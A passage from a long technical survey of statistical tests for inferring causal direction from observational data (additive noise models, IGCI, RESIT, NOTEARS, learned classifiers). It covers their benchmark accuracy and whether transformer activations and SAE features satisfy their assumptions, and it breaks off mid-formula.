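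Zhang and Hyvärinen list five classes of exceptions, and this case belongs to the one in which the pair is jointly normal after an invertible function is applied to each variable. The broader model therefore can't identify the direction for some pairs that an ANM could, because a curve in the data may now be due to f₂. The direction is still identifiable if f₁ isn't invertible, provided the functions are smooth and the noise can take any value.

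A single neuron nearly has this form. It sums its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total, so one input's share can serve as f₁(X) and the rest as N if the two are independent. But the ReLU, a common choice for that function, isn't invertible because it sets every negative number to zero. Output probabilities fit the form better. If all but two tokens have negligible probability, the probability of either one is an invertible function of the difference between the two logits.

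### Whole numbers, categories and switches

Peters and colleagues define ANMs for discrete variables, which take separate values instead of a continuous range. One version uses ordinary whole numbers. The other uses cyclic arithmetic, where the last value is followed by the first, and suits variables such as wind direction or day of the year. The cyclic version also covers some unordered categories, if each value of X has one most likely value of Y and all other values of Y are equally likely.

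Suppose an analyst records only whether a feature is on (X) and whether the model refuses (Y), coding each as 0 or 1. The whole-number version can't describe a noisy link between them, because adding noise to an f(X) that changes with X would sometimes give Y a value other than 0 or 1. The cyclic version can describe a link in which noise flips Y at the same rate whether the feature is on or off.

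Suppose the feature is on for 20 per cent of prompts and the flip rate is 10 per cent. The model then refuses 26 per cent of prompts. In the reverse direction, the feature is off in 31 per cent of refusals and on in only 3 per cent of non-refusals. These rates differ, so no cyclic ANM fits from refusal to feature. If the feature were on for exactly half the prompts, both reverse rates would be 10 per cent and a cyclic ANM would fit in both directions.

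Peters and colleagues advise against choosing f by squared error, because the test depends on how independent the residual is. Even when each variable has only ten values, there are ten billion possible functions, too many to try, so they use a heuristic search.

Discrete models are relevant because tokens, refusals and whether an SAE unit is active are all discrete. The unit's full value fits these models less well, because it is exactly zero on most inputs and varies continuously on the rest. To use a discrete ANM, an analyst has to reduce the value to on or off, or to a few levels, and loses information about how strongly the unit is active.

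### Relations without noise

If Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible, the regression errors are zero in both directions, so their independence from the input can't show which variable is the cause. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) describes information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), which is meant for this situation. Instead of making an assumption about noise, IGCI assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function that produces the effect. In particular, values of the cause are no more common where f is steep than where it is flat.

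The effect's values then bunch together where f is flat, which is where its inverse is steep. So in the wrong direction, the input's density is related to the function's slope.

To measure this, the analyst rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1. If f is increasing and X has density p, the score is

C(X→Y) = ∫₀¹ log f′(x) p(x) dx

which is the average logarithm of the slope over the data. IGCI infers X → Y if the score is negative and Y → X if it is positive. The reason is that f rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, so its average slope is 1. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of log f′ over the interval is at most zero. If p is unrelated to the slope, averaging over the data gives about the same result. The score for the reverse direction is the same number with the opposite sign.

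For example, if X is uniform on [0, 1] and Y = X², the slope is 2x, and the integral of log(2x) from 0 to 1 is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. Because this is negative, IGCI correctly infers X → Y. With real data, the analyst sorts the points by x and averages the logarithms of the slopes between neighbours. For x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their logarithms average −0.22.

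IGCI's answer depends on its assumption about the cause's distribution. Suppose X still causes Y through Y = X², but X has density 2x, so large values are more common. Y is then uniform, the score is about +0.19, and IGCI gives the wrong direction, Y → X.

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) offers a more intuitive interpretation. Since the average slope is 1, the slope can be 10 or more on at most a tenth of the interval. If most of the data lie in that tenth, it is hard to believe that the input was chosen without regard to the function.

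IGCI cannot infer a direction if f is a straight line, because both scores are then zero. Mooij and colleagues add that it needs low noise and strong curvature, and that repeated values make the slope between neighbouring points undefined.

The method is relevant because a network normally computes the same activations every time it processes the same prompt. But a logit is rarely a function of one feature alone, since many other activations also affect it. A neuron's value before and after a smooth, increasing nonlinearity would be a more suitable pair. SAE units are a poor fit because many of their values are exactly zero.

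### Unrecorded steps between cause and effect

Suppose that X affects M and M affects Y, each with additive noise, and that nobody recorded M. The pair X, Y need not follow an ANM. Meier, Hiremath and colleagues (2025), in *When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators*, give the example

M = X² + N₁ and Y = M² + N₂

where X, N₁ and N₂ are independent and normal with variance 1. Substituting for M gives

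Y = X⁴ + 2X²N₁ + N₁² + N₂

The term 2X²N₁ multiplies noise by a function of the cause, so the variance of Y given X, which is 4X⁴ + 3, rises from 3 at X = 0 to 67 at X = 2. A location-scale model doesn't fit either, because the shape of the noise changes along with its spread. At X = 0 the noise is N₁² + N₂, which is lopsided, but at large X the symmetric term 2X²N₁ dominates.

If the second step were linear, it would multiply N₁ by a constant and the pair would still follow an ANM. Meier and colleagues show that additivity fails exactly when Y depends nonlinearly on some mediator (an intermediate variable such as M). In that case, testing both directions would give no answer even with unlimited data, and comparing scores could give the wrong answer.

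This extension probably matters most for networks. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 5 can affect the logits through the attention blocks and MLPs of seven later layers, most of them nonlinear. Recording only the feature and the logit leaves out all of these intermediate steps.

The remedy that Meier and colleagues propose, bivariate denoising diffusion (BiDD), borrows its training method from image generators:

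1. Add random normal noise ε to Y.
2. Train a network to predict ε from the noisy Y and the clean X.
3. Measure the mutual information between the predicted noise and X.
4. Do the same with X and Y exchanged, and infer that the clean variable with the weaker dependence is the cause.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for Y = X + N with non-normal N. Subtracting X from the noisy Y leaves N + ε, which contains all the available information about ε, so the best prediction of ε uses only this sum and is independent of X. In the reverse direction, subtracting Y from the noisy X leaves ε − N. But Y also contains information about N, so the best prediction uses both ε − N and Y, and Meier and colleagues prove that it is statistically dependent on Y.

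They prove that the rule finds the right direction, given unlimited data, when there is no nonlinear mediator. For the other cases, they offer only a conjecture and experiments. In those cases, the predicted noise can depend on the clean variable in both directions, so the rule works only if the dependence is weaker in the true direction. In the example with M, the added noise is fairly easy to detect at X = 0, where Y varies little, and almost impossible to detect at X = 2.

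### Ordering many variables by their residuals

With more than two variables, the goal is to find a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows from causes to effects in which no path leads back to its starting point. Tests of residual independence can give the causal order of the variables.

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent, non-normal noise. One version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable with no causes among the others. Regressing each of the others on this variable should leave residuals that are independent of it. The algorithm puts this variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats the search.

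RESIT (regression with subsequent independence test), by Peters and colleagues, allows curved relationships and starts from the other end:

1. Regress each variable on all the others and measure how strongly its residual depends on them.
2. Put the variable with the least dependent residual last in the order and set it aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining variables until none are left.
4. For each variable, try removing its candidate causes one at a time. If the residual stays independent of all the earlier variables, leave that cause out.

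In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, C's own noise affects neither A nor B. Regressing C on A and B leaves only that noise, which is unrelated to either variable, so C goes last in the causal order. Regressing B on A and C leaves a residual that is generally related to C, because C contains both B's noise and its own.

Peters and colleagues prove that RESIT recovers the right graph if the independence tests make no errors, there are no hidden common causes and the variables follow an identifiable ANM. They also show that any class of models that identifies the direction for pairs can identify whole graphs. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* (2026) proves a similar result for location-scale models. Klippert and colleagues adapt RESIT to these models by using standardised residuals.

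The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. For an SAE with 6,144 units, steps 1 to 3 would take about 19 million regressions, many of them with thousands of inputs. Klippert and colleagues also warn that a mistake early in the search can carry over into later steps.

In a network, the order of the layers makes most of this search unnecessary. Step 4 is more useful because it addresses whether a link exists, but it relies on having recorded every common cause. Peters and colleagues consider a hidden Z that affects both X and Y when neither affects the other. No graph of X and Y alone is then correct, because a graph without an arrow implies that the two are unrelated, and an arrow in either direction implies an effect that an intervention wouldn't produce.

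### Fitting a whole graph by prediction error

NOTEARS and DAGMA also return an acyclic graph, but they do not test whether residuals are independent. They fit all the arrows at once by minimising prediction error. In the linear version, a matrix W holds a weight wⱼᵢ for the effect of each variable j on each variable i, and the algorithm minimises the average over the data of

Σᵢ (xᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ)²

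plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which removes weak arrows.

Without a further condition, the best fit would usually contain loops. NOTEARS rules them out by requiring

trace(exp(W∘W)) = d

where W∘W is the matrix of squared weights and d is the number of variables. The diagonal of the kth power of this matrix adds up the strength of all loops with k arrows. None of these terms can be negative, so the trace equals d only if there are no loops. DAGMA uses another smooth function that is zero only for acyclic graphs, d log s − log det(sI − W∘W), with s large enough to keep the determinant positive. Both conditions let a computer search by gradient descent instead of checking graphs one by one.

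The arrow with the lowest prediction error can depend on the units of measurement. Take again the made-up network with Y = 1.6X + M, where X has variance 1.25 and M has variance 0.8. Leaving out the penalty, the total error is the variance of the variable without a cause plus the residual variance of the other:

| Units | Error for X → Y | Error for Y → X | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 + 0.80 = 2.05 | 4.00 + 0.25 = 4.25 | X → Y |
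| Y divided by 10 | 1.25 + 0.008 = 1.258 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | Y → X |
| Both scaled to variance 1 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 | Tie |

All the variables here are normally distributed, so a residual test would correctly give no answer in any units. Prediction error gives an answer in two of the three cases, and one of those answers is wrong.

In each row, the two numbers being added have the same product for both directions. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so prediction error favours the true direction if the cause and the noise have equal variances. *Smoothing the Landscape* (2026), which fits graphs of this general type, therefore assumes that the errors are either non-normal or normal with equal variances. But a linear fit by squared error uses only variances and covariances, so it can't use non-normality to find the direction.

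These methods are attractive when there are thousands of features, because they avoid millions of separate tests. But a feature has no natural unit, because doubling every weight in its direction φ doubles its recorded values without changing the network. Putting all features on the same scale removes this arbitrary choice of unit, but Meier and colleagues note that it also makes error-minimising methods perform worse.

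### Tests learned from synthetic pairs

The remaining approach is to train a classifier on examples whose causal direction is known, instead of designing a test around one model. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, by Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, introduces such a classifier, the neural causation coefficient (NCC). It takes a scatterplot of two variables, X and Y, and outputs a probability that X causes Y.

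Real pairs with known directions are scarce, so the researchers generated artificial ones. For each pair, they drew the cause from a mixture of one to five normal distributions and the function from random smooth curves with four or five control points. They then added normal noise whose spread changed with the cause, and rescaled both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. They put every scatterplot in the training set twice, once labeled "X causes Y" and once with the axes swapped and the opposite label.

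The NCC has two parts. A small network e converts each point into a list of numbers. The NCC averages these lists over all m points, and a second small network c classifies the average:

s(x, y) = c( (1/m) Σⱼ e(xⱼ, yⱼ) )

Because of the averaging, the order of the points doesn't matter and their number can vary. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained both parts together, so the NCC learned which properties of a scatterplot to use. If s is near 1 when Y causes X, the final probability that X causes Y is

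½ (1 − s(x, y) + s(y, x))

Exchanging the variables turns this probability p into 1 − p, so the two directions can't both get a high score.

The NCC scales better than the kernel-based additive noise tests, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of points rather than to the cube of that number. It can also learn from several kinds of mechanism at once. Its reliability depends on how closely new data resemble the training pairs. The training data were continuous and had no pile-up of values at zero, so when Lopez-Paz and colleagues applied the NCC to an image network, they used the feature scores from before the ReLU.

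They also trained a variant for weakly related variables, adding scatterplots in which they had shuffled one variable at random and giving these a target probability of ½. The variant learned to recognise unrelated pairs, but its training set had no pairs linked only by a hidden common cause. According to Klippert and colleagues, newer learned systems such as CDFM and FoundCause handle hidden common causes, though such systems lack formal guarantees.

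## How accurate these tests are where the answer is known

Analysts usually can't check a causal-direction test's assumptions using the data they want to analyze, so researchers measure the test's accuracy on variables whose causal relationship is known. On real data, the additive noise test is right a little over 60 per cent of the time, and the best alternatives are right about 80 per cent of the time. On simulated data, the additive noise test's accuracy can be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent, depending on how noise enters the simulation.

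### The Tübingen pairs

The standard collection of real data is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 100 pairs of variables that Mooij and colleagues assembled from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine, engineering and economics. The pairs include the age and shell weight of abalone (a sea snail), the cement content and strength of concrete, and people's alcohol consumption and liver enzyme levels.

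Mooij and colleagues chose pairs whose causal direction seemed clear from the meaning of the variables, often with a thought experiment in support, but didn't establish the directions by experiment. For example, lifting a thermometer with a balloon would change its reading, but heating a weather station wouldn't raise its altitude. They accept that hidden common causes may contribute to some of the correlations. German mountains, for instance, are in the south and far from the sea, and both facts affect temperature. But every pair is supposed to have a real causal link. The benchmark has no pairs that are correlated only through a common cause, so a high score isn't evidence that a test could recognise such a pair.

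Many of the pairs share a dataset. For example, seven relate the age of abalone to a measure of their size, so a method that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Mooij and colleagues therefore give each dataset a total weight of 1 and split it among its pairs, so each abalone pair counts for 1/7. They also leave out five pairs in which a variable has several dimensions.

Methods are scored on accuracy and on the area under the curve (AUC). Accuracy is the weighted share of pairs for which a method names the right direction, and random guessing averages 50 per cent. AUC also takes confidence into account. The method gives each pair a score that is high if X → Y looks likely and low if Y → X does. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair whose true direction is X → Y scores higher than a randomly chosen pair whose true direction is Y → X. Random scores average 0.5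 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The original additive noise test had an accuracy of 63 ± 10 per cent and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. The higher AUC suggests that the test was right more often when its two scores were far apart.

An accuracy of 63 per cent is weak evidence that the test does better than chance. If the 37 datasets were independent, it would correspond to about 23 right answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. Mooij and colleagues also compared 37 versions of their methods, which makes it more likely that one of them did well by luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that an accuracy of 65 per cent would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant.

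Information-geometric causal inference, the method for relations without noise, was much less stable. Its original versions beat chance on the Tübingen pairs, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to the standardised data reduced their accuracy to chance. The noise was far too small to matter scientifically, but it separated values that rounding had made identical, and the method depends on the gaps between neighbouring values.

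### Scores since 2017

In 2017 Lopez-Paz and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy for the neural causation coefficient, a classifier they trained on artificial scatterplots. The best scores in 2026 are about the same.

*Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) compares eleven methods on 99 of the pairs. GRCI, a 2023 method that lets the noise grow or shrink with the cause, had the highest weighted accuracy, at 81.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 70 to 90). The paper also gives results for two sets of 100 simulated pairs, both using S-shaped functions. In one set the noise is simply additive, and in the other its spread changes with the cause.

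| Method | Simulated, additive noise | Simulated, changing noise | Tübingen, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESIT (additive noise test) | 100% | 3% | 62.0% |
| LOCI (location-scale noise, neural networks) | 100% | 89% | 62.1% |
| QCCD (compares quantile regressions) | 82% | 96% | 77.1% |
| GRCI (location-scale noise) | 94% | 87% | 81.6% |

The additive noise test has not improved on real data since 2014. Without the weights, its accuracy in this comparison was only 52.5 per cent. Accuracy gains since 2014 have come mostly from methods that allow more complicated noise, though LOCI's result shows that allowing such noise does not guarantee a gain.

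Other recent results are mostly lower. In October 2026 Klippert and colleagues measured 77.3 per cent for ROCHE, a location-scale method designed for heavy-tailed noise. Their own method scored 71.7 per cent, though it averaged 90 per cent over 19 mostly artificial benchmarks. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) reports that, on all 100 pairs, a new method scored 62 per cent and LiNGAM, which assumes straight-line relationships, scored 44 per cent. Two versions of the method in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) scored 66.3 and 54.1 per cent on 98 pairs.

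Models pretrained on large amounts of synthetic data have not clearly done better either. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) report in *FoundCause* that their model got 78 of 102 pairs right (76.5 per cent), but only 68.4 per cent with the usual weighting of pairs. Klippert and colleagues ran the model on 99 pairs and got a weighted accuracy of 61.0 per cent.

Small differences in procedure can change a score by several points. In the preliminary paper *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) reran several methods without tuning and required an answer for every pair. SLOPE, which chooses the direction that allows a shorter description of the data, scored 77.2 per cent, down from the published 82.4. Leaving out the two pairs for which SLOPE originally gave no answer raised the score to 81.7. Two pairs can make that much difference because some pairs carry the full weight of a dataset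 in the score.

Choosing a model after seeing the results also raises a test's score. RECI, which picks the direction with the smaller regression error, scored 70.7 per cent with the type of curve its developers had found to work best on real data, and about 63 to 65 per cent with a type chosen in advance.

Stienstra's own method is simple and uses a file compressor. It sorts the data by X and compresses the sequence of changes in Y, repeats this with X and Y swapped, and picks the direction that compresses better. On the 100 pairs used for SLOPE, it scored 76.0 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from SLOPE's 77.2. The benchmark therefore seems too small to rank the leading methods, and a score in the high 70s doesn't seem to require an accurate model of how causes produce effects.

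The compressor also needed a lot of data. It was 76.7 per cent accurate on the longer datasets at full length. When Stienstra cut them to 30 points, accuracy fell to chance, and with up to 250 points it was about 55 to 61 per cent.

### Too little noise and too much

An additive noise test needs some noise, but not so much that the effect of X disappears. Kap's master's thesis, *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (2021), tested 199 noise levels, from one hundredth of the cause's scale to 100 times that scale. At each level, Kap simulated Y = X + N and Y = X³ + N with normal, uniform or Laplace distributions. Each setting had 100 runs of 1,000 points, with 800 for fitting the regression and 200 for the test. Kap also compared twelve ways of scoring the residuals, including HSIC, the usual measure of dependence.

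| Relation | Cause | Noise | Noise levels at which the test worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + N | Normal | Normal | None: about 50% accuracy throughout |
| Y = X + N | Normal | Uniform | 0.5 to 7: above 80% for most scores |
| Y = X + N | Normal | Laplace | 0.38 to 2: above 90% with HSIC |
| Y = X + N | Uniform | Normal | 0.2 to 1: above 95% with HSIC |
| Y = X³ + N | Normal | Normal | 0.4 to 25: almost 100% for all scores |

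The top row shows the linear-Gaussian exception, in which both directions fit equally well. In the other linear cases, the test fails when the noise is very small, because Y is nearly a copy of X and the backward residual is almost pure noise, nearly independent of Y. It also fails when the noise is very large, because Y hardly depends on X and both models fit.

The choice of score affects accuracy when the noise level is very low or very high. With a uniform cause and normal noise, one entropy-based score identified the correct direction in every run at noise levels from 0.08 to 2. Above 2, its accuracy stayed over 70 per cent, while that of the other scores fell towards 50. With the cubic relation, a few scores stayed close to 100 per cent over the whole range, but most fell below 90 when the noise level was under about 0.3.

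The conditions were favourable because the noise was additive, there was no hidden common cause, and Kap used a regression suited to the known form of the relation. Even so, the upper limits may be a problem for neural networks. At a noise level of 2, a uniform cause accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance of Y, and a single feature among thousands could easily account for less of a logit's variance.

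### When simulated data contain an easier clue

The true direction is certain in a simulation, but simulations can make a method look more accurate than it is. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to increase along the causal order in simulated additive noise models. A method can then recover much of that order by sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance.

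The reason is that each step adds new noise to what the variable inherits from its causes. Take a chain in which every variable equals a weight times the previous one plus noise with variance 1. A common choice in simulations is to draw the size of each weight evenly between 0.5 and 2, which makes its average square 1.75. The average variances of the first four variables are then

1, 2.75, 5.8 and 11.2

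because each is 1.75 times the one before, plus 1. For a single pair X → Y with equal noise variances, Y has the larger variance whatever the weight, so sorting is always right.

Reisach and colleagues measure this with "varsortability", the share of directed paths on which the variable at the end has more variance than the one at the start. They built a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On common simulated benchmarks, it matched methods such as NOTEARS, which fit a whole graph by minimising prediction error. After the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, those methods no longer recovered the true graph.

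Rescaling the variables doesn't affect tests of residual independence if the analyst adjusts the kernel width to match. Mooij and colleagues standardised every variable before running their tests.

But rescaling doesn't remove every clue of this kind. Reisach and colleagues found that the simulations also leave a pattern in the correlations, which a method could exploit even in standardised data. Daniušis found another clue in the shapes of the individual distributions. He scored each standardised variable by how closely its values cluster, ignoring how the two variables relate, and named the less clustered one as the cause. This rule was right for at least 92 per cent of pairs in each of five popular simulated sets, but its weighted accuracy on the Tübingen pairs was 34.5 per cent, well below chance. A method that relied on this clue would therefore do very well in simulation and badly on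 real data.

The additive noise test scored only 3 per cent on simulated pairs with changing noise, because on almost every pair the residual depended less on the input in the wrong direction than in the right one. When a test's assumptions fail, it can therefore be wrong almost every time, rather than about half the time as with random guessing.

### Systems with known wiring

Machines and detailed simulations offer a test closer to the neural network case, because researchers know which parts affect which. Klippert and colleagues used 10,000 measurements, made without targeted interventions, from a light tunnel, a physical device in which the settings of light sources and polarisers affect several sensors. The system has 20 variables and 39 known causal arrows.

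RESIT, the many-variable version of the additive noise test, produced an ordering of the variables that contradicted 38 of the 39 arrows. The ordering from the version that Klippert and colleagues adapted for changing noise contradicted 12. Among models pretrained on synthetic data, FoundCause's ordering contradicted none and CDFM's contradicted one. Klippert and colleagues caution that comparisons with pretrained models are difficult here because the process behind the data was already known. FoundCause did less well on the Tübingen pairs, where the same researchers measured its accuracy at 61 per cent.

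Brain researchers also want to know which regions influence which, but they mostly have only recordings. In *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, Smith and colleagues (2011) simulated 28 kinds of brain-scan data from networks of 5 to 50 regions. They generated activity in a known network, converted it into the slow blood-flow signal that a scanner measures, and added noise. A typical simulated scan lasted ten minutes and gave 200 time points.

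In good conditions, the best methods detected more than 90 per cent of the true connections. One of these was partial correlation, which measures how two regions vary together after accounting for the others. Finding the direction of a connection was much harder. The best method for this, Patel's τ, compares how often region A is active when B is with how often B is active when A is. It was right about 65 per cent of the time, while most other methods, including LiNGAM, were close to chance.

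The good results for detecting connections depended on recording nearly every relevant region, so that partial correlation could account for common causes. Badly drawn regions, which mixed signals from different parts of the network, severely reduced accuracy. Data from a neural network could have both problems, since some activations may be missing and some features may mix several concepts.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,500 transistors, running three video games. To look for influences between parts of the chip, they used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of a second signal made from the second signal's own past. Unlike an additive noise test, this method relies on lagged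 prediction and needs a time series.

The analysis got some relationships right and others wrong. It correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits. But in the game Pitfall, it failed to detect that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, affects the registers, the chip's small working stores. In Donkey Kong, it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The complete wiring diagram made it possible to check these findings, but someone with only the recordings could not have told which were correct.

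### What to expect from thousands of pairs

Suppose an analyst runs a direction test on 10,000 pairs of features from different layers of a network, and every pair has a real causal link. If accuracy were the same as on the Tübingen pairs, the additive noise test would get about 3,700 directions wrong, and a method with 82 per cent accuracy would get about 1,800 wrong.

Keeping only confident answers would reduce the error rate. In Stienstra's test of the file compressor, 88.4 per cent of the more confident half of the answers were correct. At that rate, about 580 of the analyst's 5,000 remaining answers would be wrong. These figures could be far too optimistic, though, because all the pairs come from the same network. If the network's noise resembled that in the simulated pairs on which the additive noise test scored 3 per cent, that test would get about 9,700 of the 10,000 directions wrong.

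A bigger problem is that most correlated features may not influence each other at all. Daniušis points out that an analyst can screen out unrelated pairs with an independence test, but that this can't rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 500 of the 10,000 pairs have a causal link and the other 9,500 only share a cause. A test that always names a direction will still produce 10,000 arrows. With 82 per cent accuracy on the linked pairs, the number of correct arrows is

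0.82 × 500 = 410

so about 96 per cent of the arrows are wrong. A perfect direction test would get all 500 linked pairs right, and 95 per cent of its arrows would still be wrong. The order of the layers already gives the analyst those 500 directions, but it doesn't show which 500 pairs are linked.

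## Do a network's activations meet the assumptions of the tests?

An additive noise test finds the right direction if one variable causes the other, nothing hidden affects both, and the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. A network's activations usually violate at least one of these conditions. But for most pairs, an analyst can work out the possible direction without a test.

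### What the order of computation settles

Within one pass through the network, a feature can affect later layers but not earlier ones. It also can't affect earlier token positions, because attention only brings in information from the current position and earlier ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps how features influence each other on a single prompt. Every feature in these maps gets its inputs from earlier layers and from the same or earlier positions.

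Together, the two constraints mean that in some pairs neither feature can influence the other. For example, in a prompt that a user typed, X in layer 3 at the eighth token can't affect Y in layer 9 at the second token, because X comes later in the prompt. Y can't affect X either, because Y is in a later layer. If they are correlated, the correlation comes from a shared cause or from how the data were selected, and a test that must output a direction will be wrong in both cases.

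Features from the same layer aren't inputs to each other either, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes them all from the same activation vector. TopK SAEs are a partial exception because they keep only the k largest values, so an increase in one feature can push another to zero. But this effect occurs in the SAE, which is an analysis tool and not part of the language model.

The output can affect later activations only through the tokens it adds to the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a structural causal model in which the logits are a fixed function of the text so far. Randomness enters only when the model chooses the next token, which it does in effect by adding an independent random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel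 distribution, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

Summarising a whole response in one number can create feedback, which the tests assume is absent. Suppose the data contain a feature's average value over each response and whether the response was a refusal. The feature may affect whether the model refuses, but if the response begins "I can't help", those words can also affect the feature on every later token. Recording the values token by token makes the order of these effects clear.

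The open question is usually whether an earlier feature affects the logit at all or only shares a cause with it. Mooij and colleagues don't claim their methods can distinguish between the two.

### A copy that nothing reads

A small example shows what an additive noise test does when two variables only share a cause. A feature D is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it drives a logit:

L = D + N

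where N is the sum of all other contributions to the logit. Another feature, C, is a copy of D:

C = D + e

where e is anything else that gets mixed into the copy. The network computes C before L, but nothing reads C, so editing C never changes L. D, N and e are independent. An observer has recorded C and L, but not D.

The test's result depends on the noise. In the following table, each noise term is either absent or drawn from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability.

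| Noise in the copy (e) | Other contributions to the logit (N) | Comparing scores | Testing each model | Effect on L of editing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | C → L | C → L | None |
| Present | Absent | L → C | L → C | None |
| Present | Present | Tie | Both rejected | None |
| Absent | Absent | Tie | Neither rejected | None |

If e is absent, C equals D, so L = C + N. An additive noise model then fits from C to L but not from L to C, and with enough data both procedures return C as the cause of L. If N is absent, L equals D, so C = L + e, and both procedures return the logit L as the cause of the feature C. This is impossible, because the network computes the feature before the logit.

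When both noises are present, exchanging C and L leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the two scores are equal. In a finite sample, one will be slightly lower by chance, and a test that compares scores will pick a direction at random. Testing each model separately gives a more sensible result, since with enough data the analyst will reject both. The average of L given C is C/2, but the variance of the residual is 2/3 if C is 2 and 4/3 if C is 0, because C can be 2 only if D is 1 but can be 0 for any value of D.

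The test can favour C → L even when the copy is noisy. Suppose e is 0 in 90 per cent of cases and −1 or 1 in 5 per cent each, while N is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The residual from predicting L from C has a variance between 0.67 and 0.77 for every value of C, while the residual from predicting C from L has a variance between 0.10 and 0.77, depending on L. The first residual is much closer to being independent of its input, so comparing scores will tend to favour C → L. Swapping the two noise distributions will tend to make the test favour L → C.

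The network's wiring is the same in all these cases. In a real network, e would come from other features that overlap with C's direction, and N from everything else that affects the logit. A logit usually has many contributors, so N is probably larger than e. The test would then tend to report C → L for unused copies, which is also the direction the layer order allows. An analyst could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the test works.

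In *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012) deliberately use relative noise levels to infer causal direction between two variables, X and Y, that are both noisy functions of a hidden cause. If X has much less noise than Y after both are scaled to the same variance, and the function from the hidden cause to X is invertible, they infer that X causes Y. They reason that X may be a slightly inaccurate measurement of the real cause, in which case it is convenient to treat the two as the same variable. They add that no mathematical rule determines when to do this. For an observer of a neural network, treating C and D as the same variable would hide which one of them affects the logit.

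Recording D as well as C helps if the copy is imperfect. Whenever C and D differ, L follows D, so a regression of L on both features gives C no weight. If C and D never differ, the two columns of data are identical, and no analysis of the recordings can show which one the logit depends on. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a paper on finding causes in time series, assumes for this reason that no variable is a noiseless function of another. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) makes a similar point about chain reactions. An observer can learn what blocking a component would do by watching what happens when it fails, but if some components never fail, the causal structure can remain ambiguous even with infinite data.

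Transformers routinely make copies of information that may go unused. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completes with "Sally". Attention heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and later heads appear to use that copy to find the right name. The model makes the copy before it reaches the second "Aunt", so it also makes it in texts where "Aunt" never appears again, and there the copy may have no effect on the output.

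### Where the noise comes from

The example assumes that N is independent of D. With some real data, there is reason to expect this. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) describes additive noise as a natural assumption when the variation comes from measuring an otherwise deterministic relation. A measuring instrument's errors are often independent of the quantity it measures.

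A network has almost no noise of this kind. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a language model's forward pass gives exactly the same result every time a server processes the same set of requests. Answers from online services can still vary, even if the model always picks the most probable token, because the server processes requests in batches and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. An analyst who ran one prompt thousands of times would have only these rounding differences to study.

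The useful variation in a recording therefore comes from differences between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features at each token position, all responding to the same text. A request that activates a weapon feature is also more likely to activate features for chemicals, instructions and danger, so N will usually be related to X.

The residual doesn't always reveal such a relationship. Suppose a feature X is equal to an earlier concept Z, and another feature is B = Z + M, where M is independent of Z. If the logit is X + B, then

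L = 2X + M

The residual M is independent of X, so an additive noise model fits perfectly. The regression implies that raising X by one unit would raise the logit by two, but editing X would raise it by only one, because B depends on Z and not on X. The test correctly identifies that X drives the logit, but the fitted curve doubles the effect.

The random numbers used to sample the next token are independent of the activations. But they don't fit an additive noise model of the token, because the language model adds them to the logits and then keeps only which token has the largest total.

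### Signals that multiply

Additive noise also means that the rest of the network can't change the effect of the feature under test. Transformers break this rule whenever they multiply features together, most obviously in attention. As Kamath and colleagues explain, an attention head gives each earlier position a score that determines how much information it takes from there. Before the softmax, the score is

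score = hᵀ W k

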